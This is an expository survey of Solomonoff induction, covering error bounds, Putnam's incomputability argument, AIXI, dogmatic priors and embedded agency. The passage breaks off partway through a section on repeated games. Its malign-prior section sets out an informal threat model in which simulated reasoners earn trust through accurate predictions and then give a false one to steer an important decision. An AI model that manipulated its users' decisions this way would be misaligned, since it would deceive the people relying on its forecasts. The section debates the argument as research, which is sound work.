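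A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of text, however. If the shortest program for the source is a megabyte long, or eight million bits, the bound allows an expected 277 million errors above 0.1. No other method could do much better on all sources, because a counting argument shows that for most sources, any method must make a number of errors proportional to K(μ).

The proof relies only on the universal prior's dominance, which any positive weights would give. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the method works. But the weights do determine the size of the bound, and there is a good case for basing them on program length. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* shows that no other weighting that a short program can approximate from below gives a bound smaller by more than a constant, whatever the source.

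### When the errors fall

A finite total does not determine when the errors occur. Consider a source that prints a trillion zeros and then ones forever. Its program is only slightly longer than a program for endless zeros, because a trillion is easy to specify. After 999 billion zeros, the universal prior gives the next zero a probability very close to 1, and the probability is still almost as high just before the first 1. That one error adds nearly 1 to the sum of squares, which is well within the bound. Short programs can specify numbers far larger than a trillion, so even a simple source can cause a large error extremely late in the sequence. For coins with an unknown bias, the typical error after n tosses is about 1/√n, but Chernov and colleagues note that the universality of the prior rules out any comparably useful estimate for a particular time.

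Levin calculated the probability that the universal prior assigns to a 1 after a run of n zeros. For most n, it is around 1/n, to within a factor that grows like the square of log n. This is close to Laplace's rule, which gives 1/(n+2). The probability is much higher than 1/n when n has an unusually short description, such as 2^40, because a short program can stop printing zeros at exactly that point. Levin warns against applying the estimate to the sunrise. Ten thousand years of sunrises would put the chance that the Sun fails to rise tomorrow at about 1 in 3,650,000, but only for someone who knew nothing else about the Sun.

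Once some data have arrived, one can say more about the errors still to come. Suppose each symbol is a whole picture of 512 by 512 pixels in 16.8 million colours, and the source repeats one random picture forever. Describing the picture takes about 6.3 million bits. With more than two possible symbols the factor of 1/2 drops out of the bound, so the total allowance is about 4.4 million. Yet any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Chernov and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this. After ℓ symbols x, the expected sum of future squared errors is at most

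(K(μ | x) + K(ℓ)) · ln 2

plus a constant, where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that specifies μ when x is available as input. The first picture already contains everything there is to know about the source, so after one symbol the allowance falls from millions to a constant.

### Sequences outside the guarantee

Convergence with probability one permits exceptions. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every effective statistical test for data from μ. Chernov and colleagues report that even on some Martin-Löf random sequences, the universal prior's predictions can keep oscillating around the true probabilities. These exceptions have total probability zero under μ, so they are consistent with the theorem, but they show that it does not guarantee convergence on any individual sequence.

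If μ is not computable, no program specifies it, so K(μ) is not finite and the bound no longer applies. An example is the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. For such a sequence, only the regret bound relative to computable predictors still holds.

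## Sequences built to defeat their predictor: why the universal prior cannot be computed

The universal prior learns every computable sequence, but no program can calculate its predictions. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument explaining why a predictor that learns every computable sequence cannot be computable. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam reasoned that a machine with the correct formula would be a "cleverest possible" learning machine, and proved that no such machine can exist.

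### A bad sequence for every computable predictor

For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence from its own forecasts. At each step, we calculate the probability that the predictor gives to a 1. If this probability is above 1/2, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

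Laplace's rule gives probability (n₁+1)/(n+2) to a 1 after n bits that include n₁ ones. Its first four steps are:

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Next bit | Probability of that bit | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1.32 |

The total loss is 4.91 bits, compared with 4 for guessing. The sequence continues 1010… forever. It is the alternating sequence that defeated the coin predictor earlier, with its bits swapped.

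Adding the missing rule to the mixture only changes the sequence. Suppose the predictor gains two hypotheses, "alternate, starting with 0" and "alternate, starting with 1", each with prior weight 1/1024. After the bits 10, the coins still assign probability 1/2 to a 1, but the second rule predicts a 1 and raises the mixture's probability of a 1 slightly above 1/2, so the procedure picks 0. The new sequence begins 1001 and then repeats 10 forever.

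The procedure works against every computable predictor. A program can run the predictor and choose each bit as described, so the resulting sequence is computable, and its program is only slightly longer than the predictor's own. If the program can only approximate the probabilities, it can use estimates accurate to 0.01 and choose bits with probability at most 0.51, so the predictor loses at least 0.97 bits per step. A hypothesis that predicts this sequence exactly has no loss, so the predictor's regret grows without bound, and therefore no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

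Carnap replied that an inductive method need only learn laws of finite span, where each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. Putnam's example of a law outside this class was that the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap doubted that any physicist would consider such a law. Carnap's restriction avoids Putnam's argument, because a program can list all the deterministic laws of finite span and mix them, but it excludes the binary digits of π. Putnam held that scientists could discover the prime-number law with their existing methods, so an adequate theory of those methods had to cover it.

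Putnam also thought scientists had a better method than any formula. They could adopt the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data and move to the next when it fails. This procedure eventually settles on the true computable hypothesis, if somebody proposes it. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) objects that the comparison is unfair because the proposals come from outside the method. No program can list all the computable sequences, so a complete list of proposals would be uncomputable. A Bayesian who received the same proposals could learn from them too. The limitation therefore applies to every method of prediction, Bayesian or not.

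### What the universal prior gives up

Since the universal prior M learns every computable sequence, Putnam's argument implies that M is not computable. Leike and Hutter give a short proof. If M were computable, the sequence constructed from its forecasts would be computable too, and would have a positive prior weight w. By dominance, M would give every initial part of it a probability of at least w. But each new bit at least halves the probability, so the first t bits have probability at most 2^(−t). These bounds contradict each other once 2^(−t) is less than w, which happens from the 1,001st bit onwards if w is 2^(−1000).

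A sequence that defeats M exists, but no program can print it, because a program can only approximate M from below. A program constructing the sequence would have to choose bits from provisional estimates of M, and some of its choices would be wrong. Since no program prints the sequence, M's guarantee doesn't cover it.

Leike and Hutter worked out how closely a program can approximate each version of the prior:

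| Quantity | Best available approximation |
|---|---|
| M's probability for a whole string | From below (lower semicomputable) |
| M's prediction for the next bit | In the limit only |
| The normalised prior N, for strings and predictions | In the limit only |
| M without the programs that eventually stop printing | Not even in the limit, for some universal machines |

Unlike M, the normalised prior N cannot be approximated from below on whole strings, because its probabilities for all strings of a given length sum to exactly one. If a program could produce estimates that rose towards these probabilities, it could wait until the estimates summed to more than 0.99, and each would then be within 0.01 of its true value. Waiting longer would give any desired precision, so N would be computable, which it is not. The last row gives a reason to accept M's missing probability. Removing the programs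 that stop printing requires knowing which programs print forever, which is harder to determine than whether a program halts.

Sterkenburg adapts Putnam's original proof, which is slightly more complicated than the version above, to show why M's predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. Suppose a program could approximate the predictions from below. It could try longer and longer runs of ones until it found a run after which M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. Such a run must exist, because M's probability for another 1 converges to 1 on an endless sequence of ones. The program prints that run followed by a 0, then searches for another such run to add, again followed by a 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences.

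The same problem recurs for more powerful machines. A predictor with a halting oracle, a device that correctly answers whether any given program halts, could calculate M's predictions to any precision. But programs that consult the oracle can print new sequences, including one that this predictor predicts badly. No machine with the oracle can calculate the predictions of a universal prior over all such programs. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the problem persists for every deterministic oracle, though reflective oracles solve it by randomising some answers.

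*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* illustrates the limit with an alien who claims to own a device that decides every statement in some formal logic. If the predictor's hypotheses are all written in that logic, none of them describes the device, so the predictor assigns the alien's claim probability zero, although a person might give it a small chance.

### Whether approximation is enough

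Putnam wanted a method that people could carry out in principle, given unlimited time and memory. Limit computability does not provide one, because someone who must issue a forecast has to stop the approximation at some point without knowing how accurate it is. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so it too has a bad sequence.

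Sterkenburg also argues that the universal prior is not the best available method. Its predictions are only limit computable, so if it counts as available, its competitors should include every limit-computable predictor. Putnam's construction, run with a halting oracle, shows that none of these predictors can match all the others. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's argument stands and that a universal learning machine is impossible.

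The opposing view treats the prior as an ideal to approximate. Solomonoff wrote in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* (2009) that its incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, in *Algorithmic probability* (2007), call incomputability the prior's main drawback and say that people can therefore only approximate it in practice. The usual approach is to limit how long each program may run and then raise the limit. Sterkenburg answers that every computable method counts as an approximation of this kind for some choice of universal machine, so the advice to approximate the prior rules out none of them.

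Sterkenburg is right about Putnam's demand, since every computable approximation misses some computable sequence. His reply about approximation is less convincing if one fixes the universal machine in advance. For any given data, the predictions then approach M's as the time limit rises, although no program can determine how high the limit must be for a given accuracy. A mixture of programs that run within a computable time limit also keeps its regret bound relative to each of them, which is a useful guarantee but no longer a universal one.

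### A predictor larger than everything it predicts

Putnam's construction also applies to predictors with limited computing time. Suppose a predictor covers every sequence that a program can print within some time limit per bit. Printing the sequence that defeats the predictor takes only slightly longer per bit than running the predictor. If the predictor ran well within the limit, it would cover the sequence that defeats it, which is a contradiction. So a predictor that covers every sequence a class of programs can print needs more computing power than those programs.

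*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, criticizes Solomonoff's approach on this basis. "Realizability" is their term for the assumption that the true environment has positive probability in the prior, which game theorists call a grain of truth. They accept that the regret bound holds without it, so they don't claim that the universal prior assumes a computable world. But without realizability, the posterior can oscillate forever, events that the predictor considers 80% likely may not happen 80% of the time, and its conclusions about averages or causes may be badly wrong. They also report that the existing optimality results for agents that act as well as predict all assume realizability.

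Demski and Garrabrant's deeper objection is that AIXI must be far larger than any environment it can model. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it is not even limit computable. A real agent is part of its environment, so a complete model of the environment would have to contain the agent, including the model itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road under construction when the builders will see the map and build the road so as to make the map wrong. No map can be accurate in this case, because the builders do to the map what Putnam's procedure does to a predictor.

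Demski and Garrabrant argue that AIXI idealises away part of the problem it should help to explain, which is how an agent should reason about a world larger than itself. They do not object to AIXI being impossible to run, and they agree that a theorist may study an unrunnable model to understand runnable ones.

Putnam's argument strengthens their case because it shows that no better choice of ordinary prior would remove the gap. How much the gap matters depends on what is being predicted. The weather does not react to forecasts, so it is unlikely to produce a sequence designed to refute them, but an opponent who can work out the predictions may do so deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant note that realizability in games can therefore be inconsistent, not merely unrealistic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a later answer, using reflective oracles to let a class of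 hypotheses about whole universes include the agents that hold them.

### Learning a rule for half the bits

A sequence can follow a simple rule in some places and no computable rule in others. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11 00…, each bit in an even position copies the bit before it, while the bits in odd positions can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, remark that any child would soon predict the even-position bits correctly. Classification has the same structure. A program that reads handwriting must predict the letter shown in each image, though the images themselves may not come from a computable source.

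If coin flips determine the odd bits, the whole source is computable and the universal prior learns the copying rule. But Lattimore and colleagues constructed odd bits for which M, without normalisation, fails to converge. Their method uses M's own rising estimates:

1. Choose a number n and start with an empty string z.
2. Run the approximation of M until the estimate for z followed by some bit exceeds 2^(−n).
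3. Add the opposite bit to z and return to step 2.

Each added bit leaves more than 2^(−n) of probability on the branch not taken, so z stops growing after at most 2^n additions. After that, neither continuation of z has probability above 2^(−n). Yet z is fairly probable, because a short program containing n can carry out these steps, and specifying n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits. For n = 30, ignoring constant factors, z has probability of at least 2^(−10) and its two continuations together have at most 2^(−29). M therefore assigns almost all of z's probability to the possibility that nothing follows z.

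Lattimore and colleagues joined strings of this kind into an infinite sequence on which M repeatedly gives almost no probability to either next bit, then wrote every bit twice. On the doubled sequence, programs that stop printing just before an even-numbered bit repeatedly hold a substantial share of the posterior weight at that point, so the probability M gives to the correct copy does not converge to 1.

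The normalised prior N does learn the copying rule, along with any other rule for which a program can determine at each position whether the rule applies and, if so, which bit it requires. For example, if M gives the correct copy a probability of 0.3, the wrong bit 0.001 and the end of the sequence 0.699, then N gives the correct copy 0.3/0.301, or about 0.997. M fails because it assigns too much probability to the sequence ending, but it still ends up favouring the correct bit over the wrong one. This result is a good argument for Solomonoff's side in his long dispute with Levin and Solovay over normalisation.

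The 2011 proof for N relied on a result that Steffen Lempp and three colleagues had communicated privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of this result. Their paper *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (October 2026) gives a proof that does not need it and also measures how fast N learns. They also think that M's failure depends on the version of the prior, and that some lower semicomputable semimeasures that dominate all the others fail on copied bits while others do not.

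The error at a position is the probability that N gives to the wrong bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the squared errors, summed over all positions where the rule applies, have a finite total, so the errors shrink to zero. The sum of the unsquared errors can still grow without limit, even when the rule is that every label is 0. On some strings of length L, this sum is at least a constant times log L / (log log L)², an expression that grows extremely slowly and is only about 10 for a string of 2^1000 bits. When a k-bit program computes the entire sequence, by contrast, the errors total at most k · ln 2 plus a constant.

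For a general rule with a k-bit program, the bound on the squared errors grows like k⁴ · 4^k, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether exponential growth is necessary. For classifiers that run within a fixed time limit, they prove a bound that grows only like k³ · (log k)⁴. Ignoring unknown constants, the two expressions are about 2 × 10^17 and 3 million at k = 20. The slower growth matters for a task such as separating black-and-white films from colour ones, where the rule is simple but any realistic distribution over film files is very complex. Solomonoff's original bound depends on the complexity of both.

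An alternative universal prior learns faster. It takes each input as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels, so its error bound doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for a classifier of k bits, its errors total at most k · ln 2 plus a constant, or about 14 plus a constant when k is 20. This holds even without normalisation, and on inputs that make the ordinary prior's errors grow without limit. AIXI uses a prior of this kind, taking its own actions as given and predicting only the observations and rewards that follow.

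## Two ways the universal prior can mislead an agent

An agent with a bad prior may choose actions that keep it from ever receiving the data that would correct the prior, whereas a predictor receives that data whatever it predicts. This can happen to AIXI, the agent Hutter proposed in 2000.

### How AIXI plans

Let a be an action and e a percept, meaning an observation together with a reward r between 0 and 1. AIXI's mixture covers all lower semicomputable environments ν in which no percept depends on later actions, including those that may stop producing percepts:

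ξ(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts ‖ actions)

The double bar marks the actions as given. Let V(h) be the highest expected discounted reward the agent can obtain after the history h, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. With discount factor γ,

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r + γ · V(hae)]

The sum runs over all possible percepts e, and hae is the history h followed by a and e. For each action, AIXI averages the immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation over these percepts, then takes the action with the highest average. The predictions ξ(e | h, a) change with the history, so this calculation already includes the benefit of anything the agent would learn from an action.

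AIXI is not limit computable, and ties are one obstacle. A program can produce converging estimates of the values of two actions, but if the values are equal, the order of the estimates may keep changing, so the program may never settle on a choice. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids this problem. Its program keeps its current choice unless another action's estimate is higher by more than ε/2. Once the estimates are accurate to within ε/4, the program switches only to actions that are actually better, so it eventually stops switching. This approximately optimal version of AIXI is therefore limit computable.

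### What the missing probability means for an agent

A predictor can treat the probability that semimeasures lose as a minor technical problem, but an agent has to decide how good or bad the lost part would be. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two interpretations. The usual one treats lost probability as the chance that the agent dies and receives no more rewards. The other treats it as total ignorance about what comes next, and the agent evaluates each action by the worst continuation that the mixture allows.

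In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the ending is death, always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1. If the ending is ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, because no smaller reward exists. Including those rewards raises the value of always taking action 2 to 4/3, so the agent should choose action 2.

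When the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation is zero forever, so the two readings agree. They can differ sharply when rewards are negative, because death then ends the negative rewards, and earlier work found that such agents may seek it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

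### Dogmatic priors

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal machine. For prediction, the invariance theorem limits the effect of this choice to a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar bound holds for an agent.

For any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ, one can construct an environment ν that penalizes any deviation from π. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. After the first deviation, ν gives zero reward forever. The new prior gives weight 1/2 to ν and weight ε/2 to ξ. It is still universal because ξ contains every environment and has positive weight.

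Suppose the agent has two levers, and π is "always pull left". The left lever gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, and the right lever, which the agent has never tried, would give 1. With ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, which become 0.990 and 0.0099 when rescaled to sum to one.

| Component of the prior | Weight | Value of always pulling left | Highest possible value of pulling right |
|---|---|---|---|
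| ν, which punishes deviation | 0.990 | 0.1 | 0 |
| ξ, the ordinary mixture | 0.0099 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.1 | 0.0099 |

Pulling left is about ten times better under these beliefs, so the agent pulls left. The resulting reward of 0.1 is no evidence about ν, because ν and ξ assign it the same probability. After a thousand pulls, the weight of ν is still 0.990. Any reward from the right lever would refute ν, but the agent has already included the value of that discovery in its calculation, and it is at most 0.0099. In general, the agent follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

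The same prior would do little harm to a predictor. The new mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss exceeds ξ's by at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If somebody else were pulling the levers, the first reward from the right lever would rule out ν.

Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives AIXI a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. With a suitable prior, AIXI follows a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends this result to classes that do not contain their own mixture, so the result does not depend on the enormous size of AIXI's hypothesis class. The proof gives each environment a copy with much more prior weight, which behaves identically until the agent deviates from π and then gives no reward. Similar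 priors can also trap agents who play matching pennies against each other.

Some of the machines behind these priors are easier to dismiss as unnatural than others. In another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, an agent with a lifetime of m steps finds all policies equally good. The machine uses the first m bits of its program as a random mask that flips some of the agent's actions, so on average the percepts don't depend on the agent's choices. This machine can be dismissed as unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. Dogmatic machines are harder to exclude. With ε = 0.01, a dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one using programs about seven bits longer, and if π is simple, the ordinary machine can also imitate the dogmatic one with a short translator. A rule that permits only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine would therefore still admit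 dogmatic machines whose π is simple. It would also leave open the choice of reference machine.

### Why Bayes-optimal agents can stay wrong

Even a reasonable prior can leave an agent with the worse of two levers. Suppose the left lever always pays 0.5, and the right one pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent gives probability p to the good case, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One pull of the right lever shows which case is true. If the lever is good, the agent keeps pulling it and gets a value of 1. Otherwise it loses one step and returns to the left lever, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying the right lever is therefore worth p + 0.45 · (1 − p), which exceeds the left lever's 0.5 only if p is above 1/11.

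An agent with p = 0.05 therefore never tries the right lever, and its p never changes. If the lever is good, the agent forever earns half of what it could have earned. Its choice is still optimal given its beliefs, because it expects to lose more reward by testing the lever than it would gain. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, would try the lever at any p above about 0.01, but for every fixed discount factor below 1, there are still values of p low enough that the agent never tries it.

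With probability one, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but it may not learn the values of other policies. Leike and Hutter attribute this limitation to discounting, which forces the agent to start collecting rewards before it has explored much, while it still depends heavily on its prior. They review several standards by which AIXI might still be considered optimal. One is the Legg-Hutter intelligence score, which is a policy's expected reward averaged over all environments, weighted by a universal prior.

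| Standard | Does AIXI meet it? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one (Pareto optimality) | Yes | Every policy meets it |
| Highest Legg-Hutter score | Yes, on AIXI's own universal machine | On another machine, the same AIXI can score close to the minimum |
| The average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero | Not in all computable environments | Requires dangerous exploration |
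| The shortfall itself shrinks to zero | No | No policy achieves this in all computable environments |

Pareto optimality is trivial because the class of environments is so large that every policy satisfies it. For any two different policies, some computable environment gives one a reward of 1 forever and the other 0 forever after they first differ. Therefore, no policy does at least as well as another in every environment.

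BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, meets the third standard by adding phases of exploration to Bayesian planning. The standard is too demanding, because to meet it BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard is also too weak, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap, a part of the environment that it can't leave and where every policy earns equally little. No policy still available to the agent would then do better than its own.

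Bayes-optimal agents do become optimal in some environments. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent sees the full current state and can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent also becomes more far-sighted over time, its shortfall shrinks to zero. Few real decisions are like this, and a class that contains every computable environment has traps. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a universal machine. Their examples are extreme, but the lever with p = 0.05 suggests that an agent can lose half its reward even when its prior isn't perverse.

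### Is the preference for short programs circular?

To exclude dogmatic priors, one would have to show that some universal machines measure simplicity better than others. A program's length depends on the machine, and any program has a short code on some universal machine. Solomonoff's weights therefore make Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest explanation that fits the data, exact only relative to a chosen machine. Defending a machine because its short programs tend to describe the real world invites the charge of circularity, since this defense assumes what the razor was supposed to justify.

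Sterkenburg argues that the razor is closer to empty. Every predictor favours what is simple in some code, because a string it gives probability 1/1024 can be assigned a ten-bit code word. He also points out that feeding machines biased coin flips generates the same family of universal priors. Two programs of equal length then usually have different weights, so the connection with short descriptions is lost. He thinks an argument for one particular machine is really an argument for particular assumptions about the data, and that it would be more honest to discuss those assumptions directly.

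A purely mathematical search for a natural machine has also failed. Markus Müller considered a process in which universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and found that it has no stable distribution over machines.

Ebtekar and colleagues replied in 2026 by replacing absolute simplicity with accessibility, which they also use against the no-free-lunch theorems. They formalize this by giving the universal machine a read-only tape, q, that holds all the information the predictor can already access. The machine and the tape together are the predictor's "information vantage point". For example, the complete text of *Hamlet* is long, but a command that downloads it is short, and the title is enough for a reader who knows the play.

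This makes the choice of machine less important. Suppose another machine needs an interpreter one megabyte long. The regret bound against predictors written for that machine would normally include about eight million bits for the interpreter. If the interpreter is already on the tape, a pointer of perhaps 30 bits can replace those eight million.

Their main theorem shows that, up to a constant, the universal predictor's regret against any rival is at most the log loss the universal predictor would save on the same data if it were also given the rival's code. A million random bits in that code don't raise this bound if they are unrelated to the data, though a copy of next year's sports results would. Nobody at the vantage point can write a program containing those results now.

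This is a good answer to the circularity charge for prediction, because it no longer requires simple hypotheses to be likelier. Accepting it also means accepting much of Sterkenburg's point, since the vantage point is an assumption from outside the theory. But it does not solve the problem for AIXI. The theorem holds only up to a constant, and the dogmatic prior in the lever example adds at most 7.6 bits to a predictor's log loss, so a guarantee about log loss is too coarse to exclude that prior.

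### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

Dogmatic priors need a specially chosen machine. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that ordinary universal machines may have a problem of their own, because some short programs simulate worlds whose inhabitants would try to manipulate anyone who uses the prior. The argument is informal and researchers dispute it. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets it out in detail. It rests on five premises:

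1. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws until intelligent life evolves. The universal prior penalises a program's length and ignores its running time.
2. Some inhabitants work out their own physics, notice that a short program describes it, and realise that their behaviour therefore affects universal priors in other universes.
3. They want something in those universes and could get it by changing a decision there.
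4. They can control some part of their world that a short program might read as its output.
5. They can find out which decisions depend on a universal prior and reproduce the data that the decision-maker has already seen.

Such inhabitants would output accurate predictions for a long time so that their program gained posterior weight. Then, at an important decision, they would output a false prediction that led the decision-maker to do what they wanted. Xu's example is a decision about which computer program to write and run next, where a false prediction might persuade people to run one that serves the inhabitants' goals.

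For this to work, the manipulators' program must be about as short as the honest one, or shorter. If the data come from a camera, the honest program simulates our universe, locates the camera and prints what it records. Our physics may be simple, but picking out one camera on one planet takes many bits. To estimate the length of the manipulators' program, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He allows up to 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life, and 2 for where and when to read the output. The total is 16 bytes, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. By contrast, he estimates that the observations surrounding an important decision contain a megabyte or more of information.

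The megabyte figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because both programs must account for the same observations and only the difference in their lengths matters. The manipulators may have an advantage in locating the camera. The honest program has to pick it out from everything in the universe, while the manipulators need only choose among data streams that feed important decisions made with a prior that favours their own world. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Considering only those decisions would then save 30 to 40 bits and multiply the manipulators' weight by a billion to a trillion. This saving must be weighed against the bits needed to specify their universe and its output, and the chance that they never attempt the manipulation.

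### The dispute over Christiano's argument

The regret bound limits how many errors the manipulators can force. If the data are deterministic and the honest program has 10,000 bits, they can force at most 10,000 errors, however long the data run. Every false prediction also reduces their weight. If they give the true next bit a probability of 1/1000, their weight relative to the honest program falls by a factor of 1,000. This is strong reassurance for someone who makes many low-stakes forecasts. But the bound doesn't control when the errors occur, and the manipulators would save theirs for irreversible decisions.

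Xu argues that a program needs no extra code to make its predictions turn false at a chosen moment, because the inhabitants decide on the change themselves. Their decision need not be certain either. In a later discussion, Christiano calculated that if they act on the plan with a probability of only 1%, the scenario loses about 7 bits of weight.

Another objection is that, although the prior ignores running time, the inhabitants would have to use real computing power to simulate other universes, and they could use that power for things they value more. Xu replies that they would need to do this roughly once and could then influence many universes, and that a world with abundant computing power could easily simulate simpler ones. He admits that they might need much more computing power if the use of universal priors depended on precise details of history.

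The inhabitants also have to know what the prior predicts. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that they live in a computable world and the universal prior is uncomputable, so strictly speaking they can't use it or simulate anyone who does. A reply to that post argues that understanding a method well enough to influence it often takes far less computing power than running it. This is true of many algorithms, but it has yet to be shown for the universal prior.

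The manipulators might also work against one another, since those in different worlds want different things. Xu thinks that one simple world could still dominate, because a world's weight falls exponentially with the length of its program. If a hundred worlds had equal weight, the manipulators in each could act with a probability of 1% and otherwise not interfere with the others.

The most detailed exchange is about the program's output. Michael Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* stresses that nothing inside a simulated world shows its inhabitants which events the program prints. In his example, a small Turing machine has 80 output instructions, each of which can print 0, print 1 or print nothing. That makes 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the inhabitants cannot reduce however intelligent they are. If they built a beacon in a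 conspicuous place, they would only be guessing that the program reads it.

Christiano replied in the same discussion that nearly all of these possibilities print nonsense and none of them reads a camera, so the honest program needs extra code as well. The inhabitants could also influence the output under many simple output rules at once, for instance by controlling the highest-energy events in their universe or by arranging matter in star-sized clumps. Christiano is right that the comparison has to be relative, and Cohen's count alone does not settle it. But Christiano's conclusion depends on which output rules have the shortest descriptions, and his estimates are guesses. Cohen also doubts that simulating life is the simplest way for a program to focus on important decisions. A program that could do this directly would have the same advantage without containing inhabitants who have their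 own plans.

Some researchers take the argument more seriously than they once did. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth observes that Solomonoff induction gives no special weight to worlds in which something is computing the predictions, although any real predictor is part of the world it predicts. He thinks this omission could allow manipulation, but he still has many reservations. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi holds that a more general argument can replace this one without relying on the universal prior. A commenter on Wyeth's post disagrees with him and predicts that the argument would fail if somebody tried to formalise it. The commenter adds that no robot in our universe could run Solomonoff induction exactly, and that the argument may not apply to whatever approximation the robot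 used.

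## Two repeated games: when agents can and cannot learn to predict each other

Other agents in the environment are a more ordinary and less speculative worry than reasoners hidden inside a hypothesis. Since the early 1990s, game theorists have studied whether Bayesian agents who play the same game repeatedly learn to predict each other. The answer depends on the game and on which policies each agent considers possible. One small class of policies works well in the prisoner's dilemma, but almost every natural class fails in matching pennies.

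### The prisoner's dilemma with trigger policies

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose an agent's rewards are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns an agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does, so in a single round both should defect. But in a repeated game, an agent may cooperate to keep the other cooperating.

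*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) uses a class of trigger policies for this game as an example. The policy g_t cooperates for the first t rounds and defects from then on. If either agent defects earlier, g_t defects in every later round. The policy g_∞ cooperates until the other agent defects, then defects in every later round.

Suppose an agent gives prior weight 1/2 to g_∞ and 2^(−(t+2)) to each g_t, starting with g_0, which defects at once. These weights sum to one. Each cooperative round rules out one more g_t. After n such rounds, the surviving policies with finite t have total prior weight 2^(−(n+1)), so the agent's posterior probability for g_∞ is 1/(1 + 2^(−n)).

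| Cooperative rounds seen | Belief in g_∞ | Probability that the other defects next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0005 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating until the other agent defects gives an expected total discounted reward of about 20.5, compared with 12.25 for defecting at once. The case for cooperation gets stronger over the rounds, so the agent's best response is g_∞. Two agents with this prior cooperate forever, and each becomes nearly certain that the other will keep cooperating.

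A different prior may lead to a different choice. An agent that is 99% sure of facing g_20, which first defects in round 21, does best by first defecting in round 20. That policy is g_19, which is also in the class. Every prior over this class has a best response in the class. Once either agent has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to defect forever too. Before any defection, the only possible history is that both agents have always cooperated, so the agent only chooses when to defect first, if ever. Each possible choice corresponds to one of the trigger policies.

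### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers any finite number of agents who play the same game in every round. It has five assumptions:

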